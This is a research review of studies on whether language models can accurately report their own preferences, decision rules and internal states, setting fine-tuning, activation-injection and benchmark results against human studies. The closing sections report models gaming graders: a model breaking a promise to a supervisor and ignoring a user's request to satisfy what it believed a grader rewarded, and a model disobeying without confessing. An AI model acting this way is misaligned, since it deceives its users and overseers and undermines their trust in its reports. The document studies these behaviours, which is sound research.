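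This is good evidence that people know something about their choices that a human onlooker would miss. They could know it without having watched themselves choose, for example because they have known for years that they hate traffic, or because they remember which choices felt close. Morris and colleagues checked whether people with more experience of renting homes or watching films gave better reports, and whether observers did better when they resembled the chooser demographically. Neither made a difference, which is some evidence against long-held self-knowledge as the explanation, but experience and demographics are crude measures of what someone knows about their own tastes.

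The observers also made their estimates by eye. A computer program given the same 100 choices would have been more accurate than the choosers, because the researchers used such a program to calculate the right answers. The choosers' advantage was therefore only over other people who judged the same evidence by eye.

### Hidden preferences in GPT-4o

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, adapted the test for language models. They used 100 fictional characters, each making one type of choice. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each type of choice involved five attributes, each with a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights.

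Both models learned the preferences well. On new choices, their estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers then asked the models, in separate conversations, to consider a choice and report only how heavily they had weighted each attribute. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights the models were using. Without fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want can't explain the result.

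In a second round of fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights for half the characters, then asked for the weights of the other half. Accuracy rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for the two models. This training also raised accuracy on 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had taught the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. One of these new characters was Jean Valjean, choosing a cereal.

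Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models with the human figure of about 0.80. That figure averages correlations calculated separately for each person, whereas the models' figures pool every character and attribute. Morris and colleagues also report a pooled measure, a standardised regression coefficient, which is more comparable to the models' figures.

| Reporter and choices | Average within each person | Pooled |
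|---|---|---|
| People, homes (same pairs for everyone) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| People, homes (new pairs for each person) | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| People, films | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, before and after report training | not reported | 0.54, then 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, before and after report training | not reported | 0.50, then 0.75 |

On the pooled measure, models without report training did about as well as people choosing films, and models with that training did about as well as people in the study where people did best. The people weren't trained to report, but they were told to pay attention to how they chose.

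A model and a person can also get the same correlation by being accurate about different things. If weights were spread evenly between −100 and 100, a reporter who knew only the direction of each preference and always answered 50 or −50 would score 0.87. The models could therefore get their scores by reporting most of the directions correctly, with little accuracy about the strengths. Few people want a worse kitchen, so a person's score probably depends more on getting the strengths right.

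The prompt's wording may have lowered the models' scores before training. It asked how "heavily" they had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that strongly preferred small condos might reasonably answer 90 for floor space, when the scorers expected −90. Training on correct reports would teach the model this convention, which it could then apply to new characters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to use the scale rather than from better self-knowledge. Asking for direction and strength separately, as the human study did, would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the scale.

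### Knowing a preference and observing it

The choice weights the models reported belonged to characters, so "self-report" is a slightly odd description. GPT-4o may have learned from the examples that Macbeth likes low ceilings, as it might learn a fact about a real person, and then recalled it when asked. Plunkett and colleagues could check this by asking the model how Macbeth chooses, without telling it to imagine being Macbeth. If its answers were just as accurate, it would not need to examine its own decisions to produce them.

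Singh and colleagues consider this the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they too note that the models may be reporting stored knowledge about their preferences rather than monitoring a decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. The human study doesn't rule it out either, since people might also recall a lasting preference. But the people had just made 100 choices that they could remember, while the models reported in conversations that contained none of their earlier choices.

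A closer human counterpart would be to teach people a stranger's random preferences by example, then ask them for the weights. The weather prediction task comes close, because people learned from feedback how much each card mattered and then rated the cards.

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), by Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, two of the researchers behind the GPT-4o experiments, describes another problem that fine-tuning creates. Training on Macbeth's choices might change how the model chooses and, separately, what it says about Macbeth. The choices and the report would both match the intended weights, but the report would not depend on the state that drives the choices. If something later changed only the choices, the report would stay the same and become false. Morris and Plunkett call this causal bypassing.

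Training can easily affect how a model describes itself. In *Me, Myself, and π* (2026), for example, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. The model then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", although the training had never included such questions. It may simply have associated each question with a word and produced that word both when answering the question and when predicting its answer.

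Training models directly on self-reports doesn't solve the problem. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on reports of simple internal signals produced this kind of bypass. Changing the signals during training, so that only reports that tracked them were correct, fixed this. Nobody has yet applied this method to choice weights.

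To look inside models for a shared cause, Atkinson and colleagues repeated the choice experiment on Qwen3 models, whose parameters are public, without training them to report. The largest model learned to choose long before it could report accurately. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only about 0.25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models also learned the choices but never learned to report well. In two of them, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices, which the researchers could not explain.

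The preferences also seemed to move to earlier layers as training went on. To test whether this mattered, Atkinson and colleagues took a medium-sized model that had failed to report accurately and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Its reports then became much more accurate. They suspect that a preference has to arise early enough in the model's processing for the parts of the model that put things into words to use it. This would explain how a model can sort or choose well by a rule that it can't state.

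They then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons. Each pair was trained on one new character, with one add-on built on the early version of the model and the other on the late version. For each add-on, they estimated how much every part contributed to choosing and to reporting. The patterns for choosing and reporting were more alike in the accurate reporters (similarity 0.34) than in the inaccurate ones (0.08). Parts that mattered for one task were much better at restoring the other in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

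This is the best evidence so far that a model's choices and its report of them can share a cause. But the 32 pairs all rest on the same two versions of one model. The late version also had more training, so some of the difference may come from that training rather than from accurate reporting. The scores also overlap, so they can't show whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through a process unrelated to its choices.

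### Whether another model could do as well

Plunkett and colleagues' control models had not seen the characters' choices, so they were not outside observers with the same evidence. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone allowed to sample the fine-tuned model's choices could estimate its weights. The Qwen3 experiment suggests that a small sample is enough. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's weights from 16 choices, using the probability the model gave to each option, and the estimates for the best reporter correlated at 0.92 with the intended weights. They averaged 24 requests to get each self-report. These reports would probably not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires a model to beat any outsider who uses no more computation.

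In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues had made a more even comparison by training two models on the same facts about one of them. A typical question described a prompt and asked for the second character of the model's answer to it. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama 70B correctly predicted these properties of its own answers 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples barely helped GPT-4o predict Llama, so a lack of data doesn't explain its lower score.

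In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time, although none of the new training concerned predictions. Its predictions seemed to be based on its present behaviour rather than on stored facts about its old behaviour.

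Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model asked for the second letter of its answer to "Near the summits of Mount…" might silently arrive at "Fuji" and read off the "u". This is a form of privileged access, because an outsider can't do it, but it doesn't reveal why the model would answer "Fuji". A renter could likewise imagine choosing home A without knowing that size decided the choice. Asking for weights is a harder test because no single imagined choice reveals them.

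The advantage disappeared on some questions. When predicting whether Llama would change its answer under a challenge such as "Are you sure?", Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Models also failed to predict properties of long answers, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. This fits self-simulation, since a model can't silently compose a whole story before answering.

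Song and colleagues tested 21 openly available models on grammar and word prediction and found no sign of privileged access. For grammar, they compared the probabilities a model gave to two nearly identical sentences with its answer when asked which was better English. If models use their own probabilities to answer, a model's answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, but they did not. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. The results were the same for word prediction, even with meaningless text that has no correct continuation.

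They suggest that *Looking Inward* got a different result because it trained its models to predict themselves and did not control for how similar the models were. The objection is fair because Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways. But the grammar study is also a weak test of self-report, since a model asked "Which sentence is better English?" can reasonably draw on everything it has learned about the language. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities also never exceeded 0.25, which leaves little room for an advantage to show.

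Considering the two studies together, Lindsey thinks models predict themselves better than they predict other models because each has access to the concepts it has learned. In his view, this doesn't show that models are aware of their own processing.

Later studies disagree in much the same way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to describe their internal features and to predict the effects of changing their activations or removing parts of their input. Each model explained itself better than other models explained it, even when the other models were more capable. Singh and colleagues reply that this follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own internal format and another model has to learn to translate it.

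*Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model on fixed explanations of its original behaviour. As training changed that behaviour, the model's explanations came to match its new behaviour better than its original behaviour. A second model, trained to explain the first, gave explanations that matched the first model's behaviour 78.5% of the time, less often than the first model's own explanations did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations helped others predict its answers more than different models' explanations of the same answers did. But those models came from other families, so a closely related model's explanations might have helped as much as the model's own.

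By contrast, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each model predicted its own answers only as well as the other model did. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that training improved self-prediction but gave no consistent advantage over other models with the same training.

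Sometimes a very simple outside predictor can do as well as the model. In one line of research, models learn to predict labels that experimenters computed from the models' own internal states. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with a basic classifier given only the input text in numerical form. When the labels were made arbitrary, so that they no longer followed the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always given the most common label.

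The type of question may explain much of this disagreement. Whether a model gives in to pressure, or changes its answer when a prompt changes, probably follows patterns common to many models, so an outsider can learn them. The second letter of an answer depends on details specific to one model. Random choice weights are also model-specific, by design, so they suit the same comparison. An experimenter could show a copy of GPT-4o without the fine-tuning the 50 Macbeth choices used to train the fine-tuned one, and ask both for the weights. If the copy did just as well, ordinary inference from examples would be enough to explain the fine-tuned model's reports.

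### What weights leave out

Unlike the "wudsy" prompt, the request for weights contains no examples from which a model could infer an answer. A report can also count as accurate even if training failed to instil the intended preference.

But weights can't express every rule. Suppose someone accepts objects that are circles or blue, but not both. Being a circle helps an object that isn't blue and hurts one that is, so across an even mixture of objects, the estimated weights for "circle" and "blue" are both about zero. The person would truthfully say that both features matter a lot, and the scorer would mark that answer wrong. Morris and colleagues assume that attributes don't interact like this. They found no strong violations in choices about homes and films, but logical rules often depend on such interactions.

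In the most similar test that involves rules, all the models scored only slightly above chance. Lindsey describes this experiment, by Laine and colleagues, in which either of two decision rules could apply to a situation and models had to predict which one they would use. The models had no training on the rules or on reporting them, so these scores may understate what a model could learn to report.

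The human study may already contain better evidence about reports in words. Before rating any attributes, participants described in their own words how they had chosen, but Morris and colleagues left these descriptions out of their analysis. Researchers could give each description to a stranger and ask them to predict that participant's remaining choices. This would show how much of the self-knowledge found in people's ratings they can also express unaided.

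## What prompts and rewards change in models' reports

Training improved GPT-4o's reports of its choice weights, but part of the gain may have come from learning how to use the answer scale. Gains from a new prompt are similarly hard to interpret, because the prompt can change which rule the model infers, how it words that rule, or how a scorer grades the wording, and any of these can raise the match rate. Suppose the hidden rule is "one of the tallest" and a model answers "tallest". With more time to study the examples, it might notice ties for the first time. If the prompt asked for precision, it might mention ties it had already noticed. Or the scorer might accept "tallest", which would raise the match rate without any improvement in the rule or the report.

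### Tips, points and training

In research on models, "incentive" can mean several things, including a promise or threat in the prompt, such as a $200 tip for the right answer. Unlike a person, a model can't expect to receive the money and spend it, and it will usually have no record of the offer in its next conversation. The promise can only work as text. It may work because high stakes and careful answers tend to occur together in the writing that models learn from.

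A model may also not believe an offer of cash. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines how models respond to a grader's preferences without stating those preferences in the prompt. The researchers expected that a model would disbelieve implausible statements, or would recognise a test and do what it thought the evaluator wanted. Offering a chatbot cash could fail for either reason. The effect of such offers on models' stated rules seems to be unmeasured.

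A prompt can also describe a scoring rule, such as "you lose two points for each wrong guess". The rule determines how sure the model should be before it answers. A person needs some reason to care about the points, such as money or pride, while a model may try to score well just because it follows instructions.

A training reward is a number that a training program uses to adjust a model's weights so that outputs that scored well become more likely. It is not something offered to the model during a conversation. For a person, the nearest equivalent is long practice with feedback rather than a wage. Someone paid a bonus for one careful description can still write a careless one the next day, but training changes the model itself, so its new habits can appear even when its outputs aren't being graded.

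### One question in 24 versions

The most systematic test of wording concerns a different kind of report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect tampering with its activations. While a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model processed a short opening exchange, they added numbers representing a concept, such as love or bread, to its activations. They then removed the addition and asked the model whether anyone had inserted a concept. The words of the exchange were the same either way, so the model could detect the insertion only from what it had stored while processing them.

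The researchers described the tampering in four ways. One description was accurate, one wrongly said they had retrained the model's weights, one was vague and one was poetic. They combined each with six kinds of background: no document, an explanation of how models might introspect, meaningless filler, a poetic text, a cheerful text about gardening, and a history of introspection in psychology.

With the accurate description and no document, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% when nothing had been inserted and 0.3% when something had. With the document about introspection in models, these probabilities rose to 0.8% and 39.9%. Average accuracy across trials with and without an insertion, where guessing scores 50%, rose from 50.1% to about 70%.

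The document's content can't be the whole explanation. The document worked even better, reaching 84%, with the inaccurate description of the method. Meaningless filler also reached 84% when the question was vague, asking only whether a concept seemed especially salient.

The model appears to have detected the insertion even when it answered "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues translated its activations at each layer into word probabilities and found a clear "yes" signal in the later layers, which faded in the last two or three. Much of the prompt's effect was therefore probably on what the model said. But the document also increased the information about which of nine concepts they had inserted, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits out of a possible 3.17, so it may have changed the model's processing too.

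A prompt that helps one model can hurt another. The introspection document reduced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. A score so far below 50% means that Llama said "yes" about 24 percentage points more often when nothing had been inserted than when something had, so its answers still contained information about the tampering, though that information was reversed.

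This task tests whether a model detects an internal change, not whether it can state a rule. Still, if a few paragraphs of background can affect a yes-or-no answer this much, the match rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of the best a model can do. Trying 24 prompts and reporting the best result would overstate the model's ability, because the top score is partly luck. To compare models with people, researchers could choose a prompt using practice rules and then measure the match rate on new rules.

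### A third answer

The answers a model can choose from also matter. In similar experiments by Singh and colleagues, models had to say whether someone had changed their activations or done nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B rarely reported a change when there was none and detected a fair number of real ones. The researchers then added trials that left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported an internal change in these trials too.

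The two available answers didn't cover interference through the prompt, so the researchers added a third. Llama performed near chance and chose the internal change too often, while Qwen strongly favored the answer that nothing had happened. Neither model could reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an internal change, even though the manipulation was written in plain words in the prompt.

Singh and colleagues seem right to conclude that success on the two-answer question may show only that a model detects something unusual. The three-answer results are harder to interpret because Qwen detected some changes when it had two answers to choose from but mostly denied them when it had three. Adding the third answer may have changed how Qwen tends to respond, as well as revealing its confusion.

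This is another detection task, but its design would suit rule reports. The prompt for the wudsy task made GPT-4 state a rule at every set, whether or not it had one. A model that could also answer "I compared the new objects with earlier ones" or "I have no rule that fits everything" might often choose those answers. Researchers could then check the answers by showing the model objects unlike any it had seen, chosen so that it should label them differently depending on whether it was comparing objects or following a rule.

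### Reasoning before the report

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, stated hidden rules less accurately than ordinary models. They gave eight models short records of chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, played partly by ordinary rules and partly by invented ones. In the chess games, for example, a piece might move any distance in a straight line and then one square diagonally. On one invented chess rule, ordinary models such as GPT-4o were right 55–65% of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25% of the time.

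These comparisons were between different models, so reasoning was not the only difference. Two of the reasoning models had only 32 billion parameters and a third was a "mini" version, while their counterparts were flagship models. Size is a less likely explanation for the gap between GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. But GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule captured the logic of the true one, and it may have favored rules worded like its own.

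Changing the prompt while keeping the same model gives better evidence. Jin and colleagues gave the reasoning models a template with separate steps for identifying relevant objects, proposing rules and checking them. They also added worked examples that avoided arithmetic, because the models often did sums with things like card suits, and limited each response to 1,000 tokens. Together these changes raised accuracy on several invented rules in chess and dice by 20–40%, and the reasoning models then did better than the ordinary ones in most of the games. So reasoning itself doesn't seem to prevent a model from finding a rule. The gain probably came from better inference, though some of it could reflect clearer wording, and GPT-4o's judgement doesn't test whether a stated rule is true in exactly the same cases as the real one.

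Jin and colleagues explain the harm with a model of how errors build up. If *e* is the distance between the current answer and the right one, then after step *k*

*e*ₖ = (1 − γₖαₖ)*e*ₖ₋₁ − γₖεₖ.

Here γ is how far the step moves the answer, α is how well the step is focused on the right question, and ε is random noise. When α is negative, the step moves the answer away from the right one. Jin and colleagues argue that the average squared error falls and then rises as reasoning gets longer, so there is an ideal length.

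That doesn't follow if every step has the same size, focus and noise. Suppose each step halves the error and noise adds 1 to the average squared error. An average squared error of 100 then falls to 26, 7.5 and 2.9, and levels off at about 1.3 without ever rising. If every step leads in the wrong direction, the error rises from the start. Longer reasoning can help at first and then do harm if later steps are worse than earlier ones, or if some chains of reasoning go wrong from the beginning and raise the average error. In either case, improving the steps should matter more than finding the ideal length. The results fit this, since the token limit on its own gave only moderate gains.

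Reasoning can also make a model's labels less accurate. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave models 15 letter strings from an artificial grammar and asked whether new strings belonged to it. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Claude 3 Opus fell from 70.7% to 62.7%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed. In an earlier experiment, people also did worse on such strings when they had to put their thoughts into words. An incorrect string differed from a correct one by a single letter, so an overall impression of familiarity may have been more useful than an explicit rule.

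Liu and colleagues didn't ask the models to state the grammar, so their results don't show whether the models would have stated it better after reasoning. Reasoning could improve the report while harming the labels. GPT-4 labelled wudsy objects less accurately when it also had to state a rule, which could be a mild case of the same problem. Newer models don't always benefit from reasoning either. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B handled individual letters better without reasoning when the prompt included one example.

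### Code, hints and many guesses

Another way to get better rules is to ask for many and give the best ones more weight. Ellis (2023) did this with the wudsy data in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*. After each set of objects, GPT-4 proposed 100 rules in English, and a second model translated them into Python. A program then gave more weight to rules that fitted the labels and resembled the rules people seemed to favor, and it labelled new objects by a weighted vote.

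Over the first 15 sets, this system labelled more accurately than GPT-4 alone and came within 3% of people's accuracy. It explained 81% of the variance in people's answers. When it succeeded on a first-order rule, its most probable sentence usually described the rule correctly. In the later study by Loo and colleagues, GPT-4 alone never ended with a correct first-order rule.

Ellis scored the labels and didn't report a match rate, but the contrast suggests that GPT-4 could at least sometimes put first-order rules into words. If it had a 2% chance of writing the right rule on each try, a single try would nearly always fail, but 100 independent tries would include the right rule 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Real tries vary less than independent ones, because a model tends to repeat itself. *From Reasoning to Learning* (2025), a survey of rule learning with language models, describes one remedy,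 which is to have the model name a one-word "main concept" before it writes each rule as code.

A match rate obtained this way would measure the combined performance of the model and the checking program. A fair comparison would be with people who write down many rules and have a computer test them. The match rate would also be weak evidence about introspection, since the program would choose the report by its fit to the examples.

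Asking a model to state its rule as code makes the rule easier to grade. Code for "tallest" has to do something when two objects tie, so the scorer doesn't have to guess how the rule treats ties. But the model may never have considered ties before writing the code. Translating an English rule into code afterwards can also add precision that the original rule lacked. In *Hypothesis Search* (2023), a language model can write several programs for one English rule and revise them using the examples. If the program that finally fits handles ties correctly, a scorer could wrongly credit that precision to the word "tallest".

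Ellis compared rules written in English with rules written in Python on another task, in which people saw a few numbers and rated which others belonged with them. The English rules predicted people's ratings much better, which shows that they generalise more like people's rules but doesn't show that they are more often correct.

Some prompts in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) give the model more help. They prescribe a format for the rule, list the examples that the model's last rule got wrong and ask for a new one. GPT-4's wudsy prompt told it to fit every label but didn't point out its mistakes. Loo and colleagues proposed a simpler hint, a list of the relevant logical words, which still seems to be untested on their rules.

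A prompt can even change the evidence a model sees. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) uses a game in which the player proposes sets of three numbers and learns whether each set follows a hidden rule. One prompt tells the model to pick a feature of the example and try numbers with the opposite feature. Given 12, −36 and −36, a model that noticed all three were even would try odd numbers. If the model's reports improve after such a prompt, the improvement could come entirely from more informative examples, whereas in the wudsy task everyone sees the same examples.

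### Guessing for points

In Louapre's *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (2026), 12 models play a version of Eleusis, a card game about finding a hidden rule. On each turn the model plays a card, learns whether the rule allows it, writes down its best current rule and says how confident it is. It can also make a formal guess. A round lasts up to 30 turns, and a correct guess scores

(31 − turns taken) − 2 × wrong guesses.

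A model that guesses correctly on turn 12 after two wrong guesses gets 15 points.

Louapre turns each guess into code and compares it with the true rule over 100 random continuations of the game, checking all 52 cards at each step. Of these studies, this benchmark comes closest to measuring a match rate, since Jin and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's ratings, while Ellis and Liu and colleagues scored labels. The test is slightly more lenient than truth-equivalence. If the rule is "the same color as the previous card" and the first accepted card is red, "only red cards" also counts as correct, because the two rules will agree for the rest of that game.

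The best time to guess depends on how sure the model is of its rule. Guessing now instead of next turn saves one point if the rule is right and loses two if it is wrong. If the rule has probability *p* of being right, guessing now is worthwhile when *p* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/3. If the model would otherwise wait *k* turns rather than one, the threshold falls to 2/(*k* + 2), which is 40% for three turns.

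Most models guessed often only when they reported at least 80% confidence. This caution helped them because they were overconfident. When they reported 80% confidence, their rule was often correct in only about 20% of cases. A guess with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.4 points on average, but one with a 20% chance loses 1.4.

The figures probably overstate the overconfidence, though, because Louapre checks the current rule on every turn when the model reports at least 50% confidence. Suppose a model holds a wrong rule for four such turns in one round, then finds the right rule in the next round and guesses it at once. That adds four failures and one success, a success rate of 20%, although the model was right in half the rounds. Counting each new rule once would be a better test.

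GPT-5.2 found the rule in 95% of rounds, more than any other model, but on average it had the right rule for 3.5 turns before reporting it. It scored about 15 points per round. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.0, although calculations from its success rates show that it found the rule in only about 83% of rounds. Ranking the models by how often they found the rule would put GPT-5.2 ahead, so the scoring method affects which model looks better at reporting rules.

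Louapre also rescored the same games as if every current rule had been a guess with no penalty. Claude Opus 4.5 would then have scored 20.5, and the gains for the other models ranged from less than three points to more than four. Every model had the same prompt and was told about the penalty, so the results can't show how a penalty affects behaviour. To test that, an experimenter could run the same rounds with penalties of zero, two and ten points. If the models wrote the same rules but guessed at different times, the penalty would have changed only their threshold for guessing, whereas better rules would mean it had changed what they inferred.

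The benchmark varies reasoning effort for one model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote around 1,000 to 1,400 tokens per turn at low effort and soon exceeded 15,000 at high effort. The extra reasoning made almost no difference to how often it found the rule. Its success rates work out at about 55 of 78 rounds at low effort and 57 at high effort.

The prompt also told models that the rules were typically simple, one-sentence statements, but some models still wrote very complicated rules. When the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the right condition but added requirements about suits and how often each rank could appear. We can't tell whether this hint helped without comparing against a prompt that omits it.

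How readily models guess also depends on the rule. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), where the hidden rule is a category of words, GPT-5.2-Chat always succeeded when the rule was "animal", but most models succeeded in at most 30% of games when it was "artifact". Even the better models guessed more often on "artifact". A penalty might therefore matter most for rules on which models tend to guess too soon.

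### Rewarding an honest account

If one training reward covers both a model's answer and its account of that answer, admitting a shortcut may lower that reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a "confession" about whether it had followed its instructions. A separate grader rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affected the reward for the answer. Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues, quoted in Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line that pays people for turning themselves in and lets them keep what they gained from their wrongdoing.

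In one example, the model had to write sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, but the counts were wrong, and it admitted in its confession that it had failed. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model disobeyed without confessing 4.4% of the time. This appears to be a share of all responses, not just the disobedient ones. If the model disobeyed half the time, it would have left about 9% of its failures unconfessed.

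OpenAI also trained a model with a weak grader that it could fool. A stronger grader scored the model's answers lower after this training, but the model's confessions became more accurate, even though the weak grader scored those too. OpenAI thinks telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a story that will get a high score.

That is plausible for word counts, which a grader can check in the text, but less plausible for rule reports. Suppose a model sorts objects by copying the labels of similar ones, then says it used the rule "not a circle". If that rule fits the labels, a grader who sees only the labels can't tell that the report is false. The false account may also be easier to write than the true one. Rewarding reports that fit the labels would then train the model to give consistent reports rather than faithful ones. To reward faithfulness, the trainer has to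 know what produced the labels. The training on reports of simple internal signals met that condition, but nobody seems to have extended it to logical rules, and OpenAI's tests didn't include reports of hidden rules.

### Writing for the grader

A training reward can also teach a model to look for what its grader scores highly. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. They trained two copies of each version further, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other implied the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

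A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when they had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Because the two copies of each version differed only in what the documents had taught them, this is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what the model did.

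In a hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The late version of the model ignored the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. A similar model might infer that graders reward short, familiar rules and write "not a circle" when it had been sorting in a messier way. A person paid for giving the correct rule might do the same.

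The two-copy method could test this directly. Researchers could teach one copy that graders reward the experimenter's rule, and the other that graders reward an accurate account of how the model sorted. Both copies would label the same objects before researchers told either one that it would have to state a rule. If their labels agreed but their rules differed, the belief about the grader would have changed the stated rule but not the sorting.
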